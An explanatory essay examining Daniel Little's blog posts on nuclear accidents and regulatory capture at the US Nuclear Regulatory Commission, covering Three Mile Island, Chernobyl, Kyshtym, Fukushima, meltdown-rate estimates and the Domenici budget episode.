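# Daniel Little on nuclear power accidents and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

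## Daniel Little's nuclear posts and the agency they judge

Daniel Little is an American philosopher of social science, a field that studies how to explain social events and what kind of thing a government or company is. He has written a blog, *Understanding Society*, since 2007. In a few posts he argues that nuclear accidents have organizational and political causes. He also argues that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, is too exposed to pressure from the industry and Congress to do its job.

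Little studied mathematics and philosophy and took his doctorate at Harvard in 1977. According to his curriculum vitae (Little, 2020), he moved from teaching into administration, ending as chancellor of the University of Michigan's Dearborn campus from 2000 to 2018. In the speech *Daniel Little Building Naming*, Grasso, the university's president, says that no chancellor in the university's history served longer. Little held professorships in philosophy, sociology and public policy, and left the faculty on June 30, 2025, according to the University of Michigan's *Report of Faculty Retirement* (2025). He was therefore running a large public organization when he wrote the first of the nuclear posts, though he never mentions this in them.

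Daniel Little describes his blog, *Understanding Society*, as "open-source philosophy" on its front page. At its twelfth anniversary, in November 2019, he counted 1,271 posts and over 1.3 million words. About eight of the blog's posts are mainly about nuclear power or its regulation. Most of these discuss someone else's book and quote it at length, so it takes some care to distinguish Little's own claims from those he is reporting.

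### Organizations as causes

Little was writing about disasters before his nuclear posts. *Explaining technology failure* (2008) discusses the common habit of blaming a disaster on bad design, an operator's mistake or an unlucky combination of small faults. One of its examples is the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986 because its booster rockets were designed with seals that went brittle in the cold. The rocket supplier's team had warned of the danger of a cold launch, but NASA launched anyway. Edward Tufte, who writes on the display of data, blamed poor scientific communication, while Roger Boisjoly, one of the supplier's engineers, blamed too much deference to the people who made the launch decision. Little argued that either explanation involves how NASA made decisions, and wrote that "technology systems are social systems."

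Ten years later, in *Philosophy and the study of technology failure* (2018), he asked what a philosopher could bring to the subject that engineers and organizational specialists would not handle better. He answered that someone who belongs to none of the disciplines may see how their findings fit together. He added that philosophers of biology have sharpened biologists' reasoning without doing biology, and that accidents raise questions of fault, which philosophers have long worked on. He conceded that philosophers tend to be more skilled at concepts and theory than at original empirical research.

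To explain how an organization caused something, Little looks at the people in it and the positions they hold. He says that his book *A New Social Ontology of Government* (2020) traced organizational failure to "actor-level features". One is the principal-agent problem, in which a person hired to pursue someone else's goal pursues their own. Others are working groups with inconsistent priorities, and people who manipulate information for advantage. An investigator can look for any of these in memos, budgets and interviews. In another 2018 post, Little adds that nobody can call an organization dysfunctional without first saying what it is for.

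Little's method has a weakness. In 2018, before he had done the research, he wrote that he expected to find that a "systemic organizational defect of some sort" is a pervasive and often unrecognized cause of accidents. His cases are nearly all disasters or near-disasters. If most large organizations have muddled priorities and poor communication, finding both after an accident does not show that they caused it. One would also want to know how many plants with the same defects ran for forty years without trouble.

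### The posts

In order, with the question Little takes up in each:

- *Regulatory thrombosis* (July 2012): why do US agencies, the NRC among them, do so badly at protecting the public from disasters? Little works from *The Next Catastrophe* by Charles Perrow, a sociologist of organizations.
- *Nuclear accidents* (February 2018): how safe is the nuclear sector, going by James Mahaffey's history *Atomic Accidents*?
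- *Technology lock-in accidents* (March 2018): why did the US industry stay with one reactor design when its own scientists had developed another that Little considers much safer?
- *Soviet nuclear disasters: Kyshtym* (July 2019): why did a Soviet waste tank explode in 1957, and why did American scientists doubt that it had?
- *Testing the NRC* (August 2019): how good is the agency at regulating? The main source is a book on Fukushima by David Lochbaum, Edwin Lyman and Susan Stranahan.
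- *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (December 2019): why is Perrow such a pessimist about government regulation?
- *High reliability organizations* (December 2019): can any organization run a hazardous technology safely for long, or is that ideal "more chimera than reality"?
- *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (August 2022): can the NRC oversee the management of a plant as well as its machinery? Here Little draws on Thomas Wellock, the agency's official historian.

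The first of the December 2019 posts reworks the 2012 post, repeating some of it word for word, so the two should not count as separate evidence. Little wrote half of the listed posts in the second half of 2019. Nuclear power was one of several cases he wrote about that year, along with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an Australian gas plant explosion and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

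Little seems not to have posted about Fukushima in 2011, which is somewhat surprising since his blog was then four years old. He mentioned the accident in 2012, in a parenthesis about cooling ponds. As of February 2026, the blog's safety category had no nuclear posts after August 2022. Little kept writing about safety, for instance in *Regulatory failure in freight rail traffic*, and he mentions the NRC in passing elsewhere.

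He also had few sources. In *Testing the NRC*, Little says he had yet to find a full-length study of the commission as a regulator, and that the *Oxford Handbook of Regulation* mentions it only twice in more than 600 pages. He settled for what he called an "oblique view" from independent experts such as Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, and from a severe report by Congress's auditors. These sources are informed, but most are critics of the agency. The NRC publishes a history of nuclear regulation, but it is a brief overview of events and could not have answered his question.

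### Why a reactor needs cooling after it stops

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms. Each split releases more neutrons, which split more atoms, and heat, which makes steam that drives a generator. Operators hold the reaction steady with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Pushing all the rods in stops the chain reaction within seconds.

A reactor still produces heat after shutdown because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. This decay heat is 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full power just after shutdown, somewhat over 1 percent after an hour, and about half a percent after a day. A large reactor makes some 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so after a day it still produces about 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about twenty tonnes of water an hour. The plant has to keep removing this heat when it no longer makes its own electricity.

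All commercial power reactors in the United States are light water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat out of the core. If the flow fails or the water leaks away, the remaining water boils off and exposes the fuel rods. The metal tubes around the fuel react with steam and release hydrogen, which can explode. Then the fuel melts, which is called a meltdown. Molten fuel can melt through the steel vessel that holds it, and radioactive material escapes if the containment building around the vessel fails too. Used fuel also needs cooling in pools of water for years.

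The explosion at Kyshtym came from decay heat alone, with no reactor involved. Little quotes a 2017 paper by A. V. Akleyev and colleagues, based on documents released after the Soviet collapse. Cooling failed in a tank of liquid waste, the water evaporated, and the remaining salts heated to between 330 and 350 degrees Celsius before the tank blew up. In 1979 a group of American scientists had called such an explosion "most improbable", because the heat from a given amount of waste is predictable and engineers can design reliable cooling for it. Little comments that they may well have been right about the engineering, but they had taken for granted that somebody would look after the cooling system.

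### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and in 1954 told it both to promote civilian nuclear power and to make sure it was safe. That left it open to what Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Gold Standard, or Gold-Plated Handcuffs?* calls the "policeman-promoter accusation". James Schlesinger, who chaired the commission in the early 1970s, understood that his director of regulation had to be independent and to look independent. This was not enough, and in 1974 Congress broke the commission up. Research and development went to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy, and safety went to the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

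Some people think the split was a mistake. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, points out in *conflict of interest yes please* that the old commission's plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and, he says, harmed no member of the public. An agency that answers only for safety gets blamed for an accident but gets no credit for the power, so it has reason to require too much. Little, by contrast, complains that the NRC requires too little. In his account, the NRC wrote the light water reactor into its rules once the industry had settled on it, but the industry did so in the 1960s, so that process began under the old commission.

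The NRC writes safety rules, licenses reactors (98 were running when Little wrote in 2019) and inspects them. It can fine an owner or order a plant to shut down. The president nominates the five commissioners who lead it, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three can belong to one party. Staff engineers and scientists draft recommendations, and the commissioners vote on them. Congress sets the budget, though the agency recovers most of the money in fees from the companies it licenses. An industry that wants a more lenient regulator can therefore try to influence appointments or the agency's budget. Little, following Perrow, puts more weight on the industry's influence through Congress.

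Little's posts describe the NRC as it stood in 2022 at the latest, and the agency has changed since then. Geiger (2026), in *The transformation of the NRC*, argues that it changed more in 2025 than in any other year in four decades, with changes to its commissioners, its mandate and its relationship with the executive branch. It now has a full commission again, under a new chairman, Ho Nieh.

A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of accidents and natural events that regulations require it to be built to withstand. Anything worse is called "beyond-design-basis", and how far owners must prepare for such events has long been disputed. Adding an event to the design basis raises costs at every plant, while leaving it out costs nothing unless the event happens.

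Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the failure rates of components and actions into an estimate of how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. Here is the arithmetic with invented numbers. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in twenty years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in fifty. If the two fail independently, the plant loses all power at a rate of

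1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 1/50,000 per year.

Analysts work through every chain of failures they can think of and add up the results. If one careless crew maintains both generators, and its carelessness disables both at once one time in 200, that alone gives 1/20 × 1/200, or once in 4,000 years, which is more than ten times worse. Analysts know about shared causes and include them, but someone has to supply a figure for carelessness. Little objects that the quality of management is hard to express as a number, so analyses tend to omit it.

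Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the industry it regulates at the expense of the public it is meant to protect. Little takes the idea from Perrow, who describes industries capturing agencies through the executive branch or by lobbying legislators. Capture is a stronger charge than leniency. A regulator may reject an expensive safety measure because it isn't worth the money, a decision that would please the industry just as much. Showing capture requires evidence that the industry's influence produced the decision and that the public was worse off as a result.

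### Four classes of failure

In *Sources of technology failure* (May 2023), Little sorts the causes of disasters into four classes, the closest the blog comes to a general scheme.

System failures lie in the equipment and in how its parts affect one another. At the Texas City refinery in 2005, the gauge on a tower could not measure more than ten feet of liquid, so the operators had no way of knowing that the level had risen past eighty feet. The tower overflowed and the refinery caught fire.

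Organizational failures come from how a company sets priorities and passes on information. Little's example is the Deepwater Horizon drilling disaster of 2010. He doesn't analyze it in detail, but he lists the usual organizational faults, including relentless cost-cutting and warnings that never reach the unit that needs them. He criticizes executives who measure safety by working days lost to injury, because that doesn't measure dangers such as the pressure in a well.

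Behavioral failures are lapses by particular people, such as a supervisor who forgets to brief the next shift or an inspector who approves unsound work. Little cites the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, India.

Regulatory failures are failures by the outside agency that oversees a company. Little's clearest case is the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration relied on delegated regulation, in which an agency leaves part of the checking to the companies it regulates. The arrangement saves the government money, but Little thinks the 737 MAX showed how easily a manufacturer can distort it.

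The classes overlap a good deal. Texas City appears under two of them. In 2023 Little classes Bhopal as behavioral, but in 2008 he had used it, citing a study by Paul Shrivastava, as a case of organizational failure in training and supervision. The two readings are consistent if the scheme sorts causes rather than accidents, and Little does say that most or all of the classes often contribute to one disaster. But this makes the scheme more a checklist than a theory. An investigator can use it to decide where to look, but not to decide which cause mattered most, a question Little had said in 2018 that philosophers could help with.

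Little lists nuclear power twice under regulatory failure, once for capture by the industry and once for the NRC's inadequate resources. The two complaints need different remedies. More money would let an agency hire the inspectors it lacks, but it would not make a captured agency more willing to act on their findings.

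## Why the accidents happened, in Little's account

Little has no post devoted to the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He discusses it only through the work of Charles Perrow, whose theory of accidents developed from it. Little relies on that theory when he writes about other accidents.

### Three Mile Island and the normal accident

The reactor in Unit 2 heated water that circulated in a closed loop under high pressure. In the steam generators, this water passed its heat to a second loop, which made steam for the turbine. At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a pump in the second loop stopped. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the pump beside it could not keep up, and automatic devices then stopped both pumps that fed the steam generators. With nothing to carry the heat away, pressure in the closed loop rose. The reactor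 shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape through it.

The operators did not know this. A control-room indicator showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed. Emergency pumps came on and forced water into the reactor. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the loop, and feared that it would fill and damage the system. They had no gauge for the water in the core, so they cut the emergency flow to about half, as they had been trained to do. More than half of the core melted, according to Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, which credits someone who arrived about two hours in with the insight that saved the rest. The containment held, and little radiation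 got out.

In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow argued that better training or equipment could not have prevented the accident. He called it a normal accident, meaning one that a certain kind of system will eventually produce, however well people run it. Such a system is complex, so small failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. It is also tightly coupled, so one failure spreads to other parts before anyone can diagnose it. The steam generators at Three Mile Island, for example, could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in some other firms' designs. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its failures are easy to understand. A university is complex but has slack, so another dean can fill in for an absent one.

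Relief valves of this kind had already failed at least eleven times at other plants. In September 1977 one stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to alert its other customers. The memo reached the customer service division and went no further until after the accident. Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only afterwards. Utilities were sending the NRC some 2,000 event reports a year, and Babcock & Wilcox's own experts disagreed about whether to leave the emergency pumps running. The instructions the company issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months.

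That is a fair defense of the operators but a weaker one of the company. Nearly the same accident had happened eighteen months earlier, so this one was hardly unimaginable. The memo stalled partly because the engineers worried about a melting core while customer service worried about lost running time, the kind of conflict between working groups that Little looks for. The president's commission on the accident also found organizational faults, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents* summarizes as poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to pass on lessons. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, likewise questions whether such accidents are inevitable for technological reasons. Perrow concedes that nobody at the utility seems to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He says one would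 have happened eventually even if they had, but the accident at Three Mile Island can't show whether he is right.

Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer, starts from the same features as Perrow but is more hopeful. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which designers work out which states a system must never enter and everyone from engineers to regulators helps keep it out of them. On this view, designers have to know that the core must stay under water and give operators a way to check that it is, but they don't have to foresee every combination of failures. Perrow's account contains a possible objection, since one Babcock & Wilcox official was reluctant to fit a water gauge in the core because it would aggravate other problems. Leveson and Perrow disagree largely about how often safety measures make other problems worse in this way.

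Little does not fully side with either Perrow or Leveson. He quotes Perrow's verdict that "the system caused the accident, not the operators", but then says that the goal should be to find and correct the organizational faults that make accidents more likely. In practice that puts him nearer to Leveson. He is also interested in research on high reliability organizations, which are supposed to run hazardous technology with very few accidents, but he leaves open whether the idea is sound. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both Perrow's theory and high reliability theory against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he found high reliability theory inadequate.

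Little uses Perrow's term "normal accident" loosely. In his post on James Mahaffey's history, Little says that its hundreds of mishaps "are indeed 'normal accidents'". One of his examples is a bomber crewman who pulled the wrong handle and dropped an atomic bomb on South Carolina. That was one person's slip and involved no hidden interaction. Perrow does not count Chernobyl as a normal accident, saying that its designers, managers and workers all made large, avoidable mistakes.

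### Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test on April 26, 1986. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need forty seconds to three minutes to restart the cooling pumps. The engineers were testing whether the turbines, still spinning, could run the pumps until then. They had already tried three times and failed, as Reason's *Chernobyl Wasn't a Nuclear Disaster—It Was a Communist Disaster* (2026) notes. The region needed the plant's electricity the previous afternoon, so the test was delayed until after midnight and left to a crew that had not prepared for it.

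During the preparations the reactor's power dropped much too low. In Mahaffey's account, which Little quotes, Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, ordered the operators to raise the power. They refused because it was against the rules, "even if they were not sure why". Dyatlov cursed them and threatened to give the job to a foreman from the previous shift. One operator, Toptunov, was afraid of losing his job and began pulling out control rods. By the time he got the power up to 200 megawatts, 205 of the 211 rods were all the way out. At 1:22:30 a.m. the computer printed a warning that the reactor was close to uncontrollable and should be shut down immediately. Dyatlov told the crew that it would all be over in two or three minutes, and the reactor exploded within two minutes.

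Little sees several causes in this. Dyatlov supervised his staff with threats. Expert engineers believed they could solve a complicated reactor problem as they went along. Leaders who did not understand the technical details demanded a result, and their subordinates were too frightened to refuse. In a later post, Little adds two causes from the historian Serhii Plokhy. Generals and party officials pushed for reactors to be built quickly, and the Soviet Union had chosen this type of reactor under pressure to produce more power.

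Another view puts more weight on the reactor's design. The reactor relied on graphite to keep the chain reaction going, while its cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons. When the water turned to steam it absorbed fewer, so the power rose and boiled more water. The control rods had graphite tips, so when the emergency shutdown pushed them back in, with nearly all of them out, graphite entered the core first and the power surged. Soviet officials blamed the operators in 1986, and a Soviet expert group admitted the design flaws only in 1992. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that designers had written to the plant's managers about the control rods three years before the accident and got no reply.

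This changes Little's account of the control room. The passage he quotes from Mahaffey mentions that an emergency shutdown could itself cause an explosion in that state, but Little doesn't discuss this. If Mahaffey is right, obeying the computer at 1:22:30 might have blown up the reactor a minute sooner. Dyatlov's bullying still matters, because it made the operators withdraw the rods. But they might have refused if they had known what the rule was for. The objection applies less to the political causes, since officials far above the control room chose the reactor and kept its faults secret.

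Schmid (2011), writing in the Bulletin, agrees that the organization of Soviet nuclear power deserves more attention. But she denies that Chernobyl was a disaster waiting to happen, and says it occurred despite continuing efforts to improve design, training and communication. This is hard to reconcile with Little's view of Soviet industry. In his post on Kyshtym, he calls its defects of organization and oversight "rampant."

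### Kyshtym

The Kyshtym tank held 70 to 80 tons of waste from making plutonium for weapons. Its cooling failed, and it exploded on September 29, 1957. The radioactive cloud contaminated some 23,000 square kilometers of the Urals.

The Soviet government kept the accident secret. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet scientist living in exile in Britain, worked out what had happened from published studies of lakes, plants and animals, which mentioned the contamination in passing. American scientists did not believe him. In 1979 William Stratton and colleagues suggested that the fallout came from weapons tests on Novaya Zemlya, more than a thousand miles to the north. They also doubted that so large an event could have gone almost undiscussed for twenty years. A Los Alamos report dismissed Medvedev again in 1982. Soviet files that came out after 1991 showed he had been close to the truth.

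The skeptics knew that engineers could cool such waste reliably, but they also trusted Soviet managers to do it, which Little calls "an entirely indefensible assumption". This is his clearest argument that one cannot predict safety from engineering knowledge alone. He blames the haste of Stalin's weapons program, secrecy, officials' indifference to the population's health, and neglected maintenance at the plant.

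Little's argument is good, but the evidence supports it less clearly than he suggests. He quotes two accounts of how the cooling failed. Mahaffey writes that a water pipe broke in 1956, and that the engineers turned off the water and forgot about the tank for a year. A. V. Akleyev and colleagues, who worked from Soviet documents, say only that the tank's temperature-control system failed and that too little cooling water then reached it. The charge of gross neglect depends mostly on Mahaffey's account. Little's diagnosis also does not fit all the skeptics. Those at Los Alamos mentioned "a history of sloppy practices" at the site in their report, so they did not take good management for granted, but they still reached the wrong conclusion.

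### Fukushima

The earthquake of March 11, 2011 cut every outside power line to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Its three running reactors shut down, and diesel generators powered the cooling. About forty-five minutes later a tsunami flooded the site. It wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators and swamped batteries and switching equipment, and all three cores melted.

Little is less interested in this sequence than in the people who were supposed to prepare for it. He draws on David Lochbaum and co-authors, who show that the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had helped to shape the rules for its own plant, including their assumptions about earthquakes and tsunamis. Reactor owners falsified reports, and regulators failed to check safety claims. Soon after the accident, a newspaper counted thirteen former energy regulators who were working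 for TEPCO or other power companies. Retired utility staff also went to work for the regulatory agencies. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, a General Electric inspector, noticed a crack in a reactor's steam dryer, and TEPCO told him to cover it up. He eventually went to the regulators, who told TEPCO to deal with the matter itself, and he lost his job.

The cracked steam dryer had nothing to do with the meltdowns, though the case shows how the regulators treated a warning. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs 2012) gives the tsunami figures, which are more relevant. The plant's license assumed a wave of at most 3.1 meters. In 2002 TEPCO raised its own estimate to 5.7 meters, which was higher than the ground on which the seawater pumps stood, but the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) neither reviewed the new figure nor updated the license. Simulations in 2008 suggested that even 5.7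 meters was far too low. TEPCO did not follow them up, and told NISA about them four days before the earthquake. The tsunami that hit the plant was about 13 meters high.

Japan's parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima accident was harsher than Little. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the inquiry called the accident "manmade" and blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators, and TEPCO". Little's post doesn't cite the inquiry, which would have supported his argument better than the anecdotes do. Regulatory capture explains Fukushima better than it explains the other three accidents.

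NISA's lack of independence may not be the whole explanation. Acton and Hibbs agree that the agency was not independent of the industry or of the ministries that promoted nuclear power. But they add that Japanese experts concentrated on earthquakes to the exclusion of other hazards and were reluctant to take advice from outside their field. Many also thought a severe accident was impossible, an attitude that Little also describes and calls complacency. European plants had improved their flood defenses after a French plant flooded in 1999, and TEPCO knew about it. An honest but badly informed agency might also have failed to examine the 5.7-meter figure.

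### How often reactors melt

Little thinks that more serious accidents are likely, and for numbers he turns to Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*. He offers their paper as a rebuttal to nuclear engineers who regard public fear as misplaced. A longer paper by the same pair, *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, gives the working. They counted four core melts in reactors built for power generation up to the end of 2011: one near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The world's power reactors had by then run for a combined 14,766 years, so

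4 ÷ 14,766 = 0.00027 melts per reactor-year, or one per 3,704 reactor-years.

With 400 reactors running, a melt would occur somewhere every 9.3 years on average, or every 8.4 years with 440. If melts occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given decade is about two in three.

Four events are a small sample. Rose and Sweeting's 95 percent interval runs from one core melt per 1,442 reactor-years to one per 13,548. For 420 reactors, that means one every three and a half to 32 years.

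The number of accidents also depends a good deal on what counts as a melt. Rose and Sweeting count Fukushima's three melts as one event because one tsunami caused them, and they leave out experimental reactors. Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, includes partial melts and counts Fukushima three times. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes any accident that damaged a core.

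| Source | Events | Reactor-years | One event per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 3,704 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | over 19,000 | 1,900 |
| Lévêque | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |

All of these are far worse than the early engineering estimates. The first big American study, in 1975, put the risk of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Lévêque thinks bad luck may explain some of the gap, but also that analysts left out whole classes of event. Early studies covered only faults that began inside the plant, so they ignored earthquakes and floods. For a fleet of 400 reactors, *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) estimates one major accident every 25 years based on past events, but one every 2,500 years based on engineering models.

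A more damaging objection is that Rose and Sweeting's average gives a reactor of 1967 the same risk as one of 2011. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, examined 174 accidents and found that the rate of those costing over $20 million had fallen since the 1970s, markedly so after Chernobyl. An average over the whole period therefore overstates the recent rate. But the worst accidents had become more extreme, and Fukushima alone made up about 60 percent of the total cost. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50 percent chance of another accident as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years.

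The industry's position, stated in the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, is that lessons from accidents lead to progressive improvement. Rose and Sweeting looked for such improvement in lesser incidents, because core melts are so rare. They found no learning in a list of 16 events from the Guardian newspaper. In a list of 99 compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the yearly rate per reactor fell from 0.010 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, a small drop for an industry whose accumulated experience had grown 150-fold. But neither list is reliable. The International Atomic Energy Agency makes incident reports public for only twelve months, and in Sovacool's list American reactors have about three and a half times as many accidents per year of operation as reactors elsewhere. This may be because American reactors were more dangerous or because Americans reported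 more accidents.

Rose and Sweeting made their estimate because Fukushima had just happened, and a count that stops soon after an accident tends to come out high. No power reactor has melted down in the fifteen years since, during which about 420 reactors have added some 6,300 reactor-years. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, we would expect 1.7 meltdowns in that time. The chance of seeing none is about 18 percent, so their absence is only weak evidence that the estimate is too high. Including those years lowers the estimated rate to roughly one meltdown per 5,300 reactor-years, or one every twelve or thirteen years.

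The claim that meltdowns will recur is reasonable, if imprecise. Rose and Sweeting also say that their results support Perrow, but that doesn't follow, because a count of accidents cannot show whether they were inevitable. Perrow himself calls Chernobyl avoidable, and Acton and Hibbs say the same of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If they are right, the accident rate reflects how badly people have run reactors so far, and the kind of reform Little advocates could lower it.

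### How many people the accidents harmed

Little reports evidence suggesting that nuclear accidents are less deadly than their reputation. He notes that the hundreds of accidents Mahaffey describes killed very few people, and that Mahaffey thinks casualties in North America and Western Europe have been remarkably low. On Kyshtym, Little calls it "somewhat surprising" that Akleyev and colleagues did not find more illness. Over thirty years, leukemia deaths did not differ between exposed and unexposed people. The researchers attributed 27 of 1,426 solid cancers, or 1.9 percent, to the accident, though the share was above 17 percent among people who received the highest doses.

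Chernobyl was worse. Lévêque cites a group of international organizations that expected it to cause about 4,000 extra cancer deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people, about 100,000 of whom would normally die of cancer. Other estimates for the contaminated areas of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia go up to 22,000. Nobody can count the extra deaths directly, because so many people die of cancer anyway.

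Little mentions these figures only in passing and never works out what they mean for his argument. He calls the frequency of accidents "alarming" in the same sentence where he says they killed few people. Accidents also do other kinds of harm. Fukushima forced some 154,000 people from their homes, and the cleanup will take decades. Such harms could support a case for stricter regulation, but that case would have to weigh the cost of the rules against the harm from the accidents, and Little doesn't attempt that in these posts.

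## Industry influence over the NRC

Little criticizes the NRC in *Testing the NRC*. Like David Lochbaum and his co-authors, he thinks the agency's engineers and scientists give good advice. He criticizes the five commissioners for rejecting that advice when following it would be expensive and the industry objects. Little gives four reasons for this.

The industry is politically powerful and helps shape its own rules. Little's main example is TEPCO in Japan, but his 2012 post cites an American case from Perrow, in which energy companies pressed Congress and the NRC to let private guards protect nuclear plants. The guards knew when each mock attack would come, but half the attacks still succeeded.

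The economy needs electricity, so regulators come under pressure to keep plants running. Little's only specific example here is the Soviet choice of reactor for Chernobyl, which is weak evidence about an American agency.

The NRC depends on Congress, and the industry lobbies Congress. Little relies on this point most, and twice quotes Lochbaum's remark that "the NRC is as good a regulator as Congress permits it to be."

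Finally, Little thinks nuclear professionals are complacent about safety.

Complacency doesn't fit well with the other three, because commissioners who sincerely believe that American reactors are safe will reject an expensive safety measure without any lobbying. A rejected recommendation may therefore reflect industry pressure or honest overconfidence, and Little doesn't try to separate the two.

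In *Why do regulatory organizations fail?*, Little argues that Perrow's theory of accidents mostly doesn't explain why regulators fail, because an agency is not complex or tightly coupled in the way a refinery is. He even suggests that the NRC might work better if its scientists, inspectors and commissioners were more tightly coupled. On his reading of Perrow, regulators fail because of interests, influence and power: their leaders have something other than safety to protect, and owners can influence the rules.

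If so, the problem need not exist everywhere. In 2012 Little blamed "specifics of the US political system" and said that France and Germany regulate risky industries much better. He supported this with little more than a link for each country, and he left the comparison out when he reworked the post in 2019. The physicist von Hippel (2019) gives better evidence in *The past and future of nuclear regulation*. European regulators began to require filters on reactor vents after Three Mile Island, while American and Japanese regulators did not. He also reports that upgrades after Fukushima will cost an average of $40 million per reactor in the United States, about $210 million in France and $640 million in Japan. But Japan's regulators had been notably weak until 2011, so a recent accident may affect spending more than the political system does.

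### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, of Harvard Business School, edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) partly because they thought capture was alleged far more often than it was proved. Under their test, an investigator must give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry sought the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss define capture as consistent or repeated, so one bad decision isn't enough.

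They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a new agency, from weak capture, where the regulator still does some good. Little never suggests that Americans would be safer without the NRC, so his criticism should be tested as a claim of weak capture.

### Senator Domenici's threat

Little's best evidence of industry pressure concerns Pete Domenici, a Republican senator from New Mexico who headed the subcommittee that controlled the NRC's budget. Little quotes Perrow, who drew on a reporter and on Lochbaum. In this account, the NRC began inspecting plants more strictly after a story in *Time* magazine, and the owners' profits fell. Domenici commissioned a study from a consulting group that the industry used, then declared that the NRC could manage with $90 million less and 700 fewer employees. The stricter inspections ended soon afterward.

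According to von Hippel, Domenici confirmed in a 2004 memoir that he had threatened to cut the NRC's funding by a third if he kept hearing complaints from the industry.

Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, place the confrontation in 1998 and view its results more favorably. Domenici wanted "risk-informed" regulation, in which inspectors concentrate on the faults most likely to lead to an accident. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, replied that the agency was already developing it. The NRC suspended its old system for assessing plants, consulted the industry, and in 2000 replaced it with the Reactor Oversight Process. The industry praised the new system, as did a former director of the Union of Concerned Scientists' Nuclear Safety Project, the post that Lochbaum held. In 1995 the NRC's inspector general had found that inspectors under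 the old system had no clear idea how to focus on the issues that mattered most for safety.

The industry plainly wanted a change and got it with a senator's help. It is much less clear that the change harmed the public, and Carpenter and Moss count a case as regulatory capture only if both are true.

Domenici may also have taken too much credit. According to von Hippel, Domenici claimed that the threat led the NRC to start weighing the cost of safety upgrades against their benefits. But the NRC's 2012 paper *Evaluation of Options* cites a 1997 handbook for such analyses and the commissioners' 1993 guidance on cost-justified upgrades.

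### The task force's first recommendation

After Fukushima, an NRC task force made twelve recommendations. The first was to rewrite the agency's framework so that plant owners would have to address accidents beyond the design basis as a matter of course. In 2011 a majority of the commissioners told the staff to postpone that one and work on the rest. Lochbaum and his co-authors thought this doomed the others, because the agency would have to argue over each measure separately. Little concludes that the NRC "left the door open to the most severe kinds of accidents."

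Little ends the post with a 2014 Senate hearing at which Barbara Boxer, the committee's chair, said that none of the twelve recommendations had been implemented. He calls this alarming, but the statement was five years old when he quoted it, and he does not say what had happened since.

The NRC had added a good deal to its safety requirements by the time Little's post appeared. In March 2012 it ordered owners to prepare for natural disasters beyond the design basis and to install more reliable vents at reactors with containments like Fukushima's. The staff's 2012 paper lists both orders as measures needed for "adequate protection" of the public, a category in which the agency may not consider cost. In August 2019, three days before the post, the agency published *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (NRC, 2019), a rule that made the disaster order part of its general regulations. When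 the commissioners approved the rule, the NRC (2019) explained that owners must keep the resources and procedures to cool the core and the fuel pool and to preserve the containment. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* in the eCFR, the online text of federal regulations.

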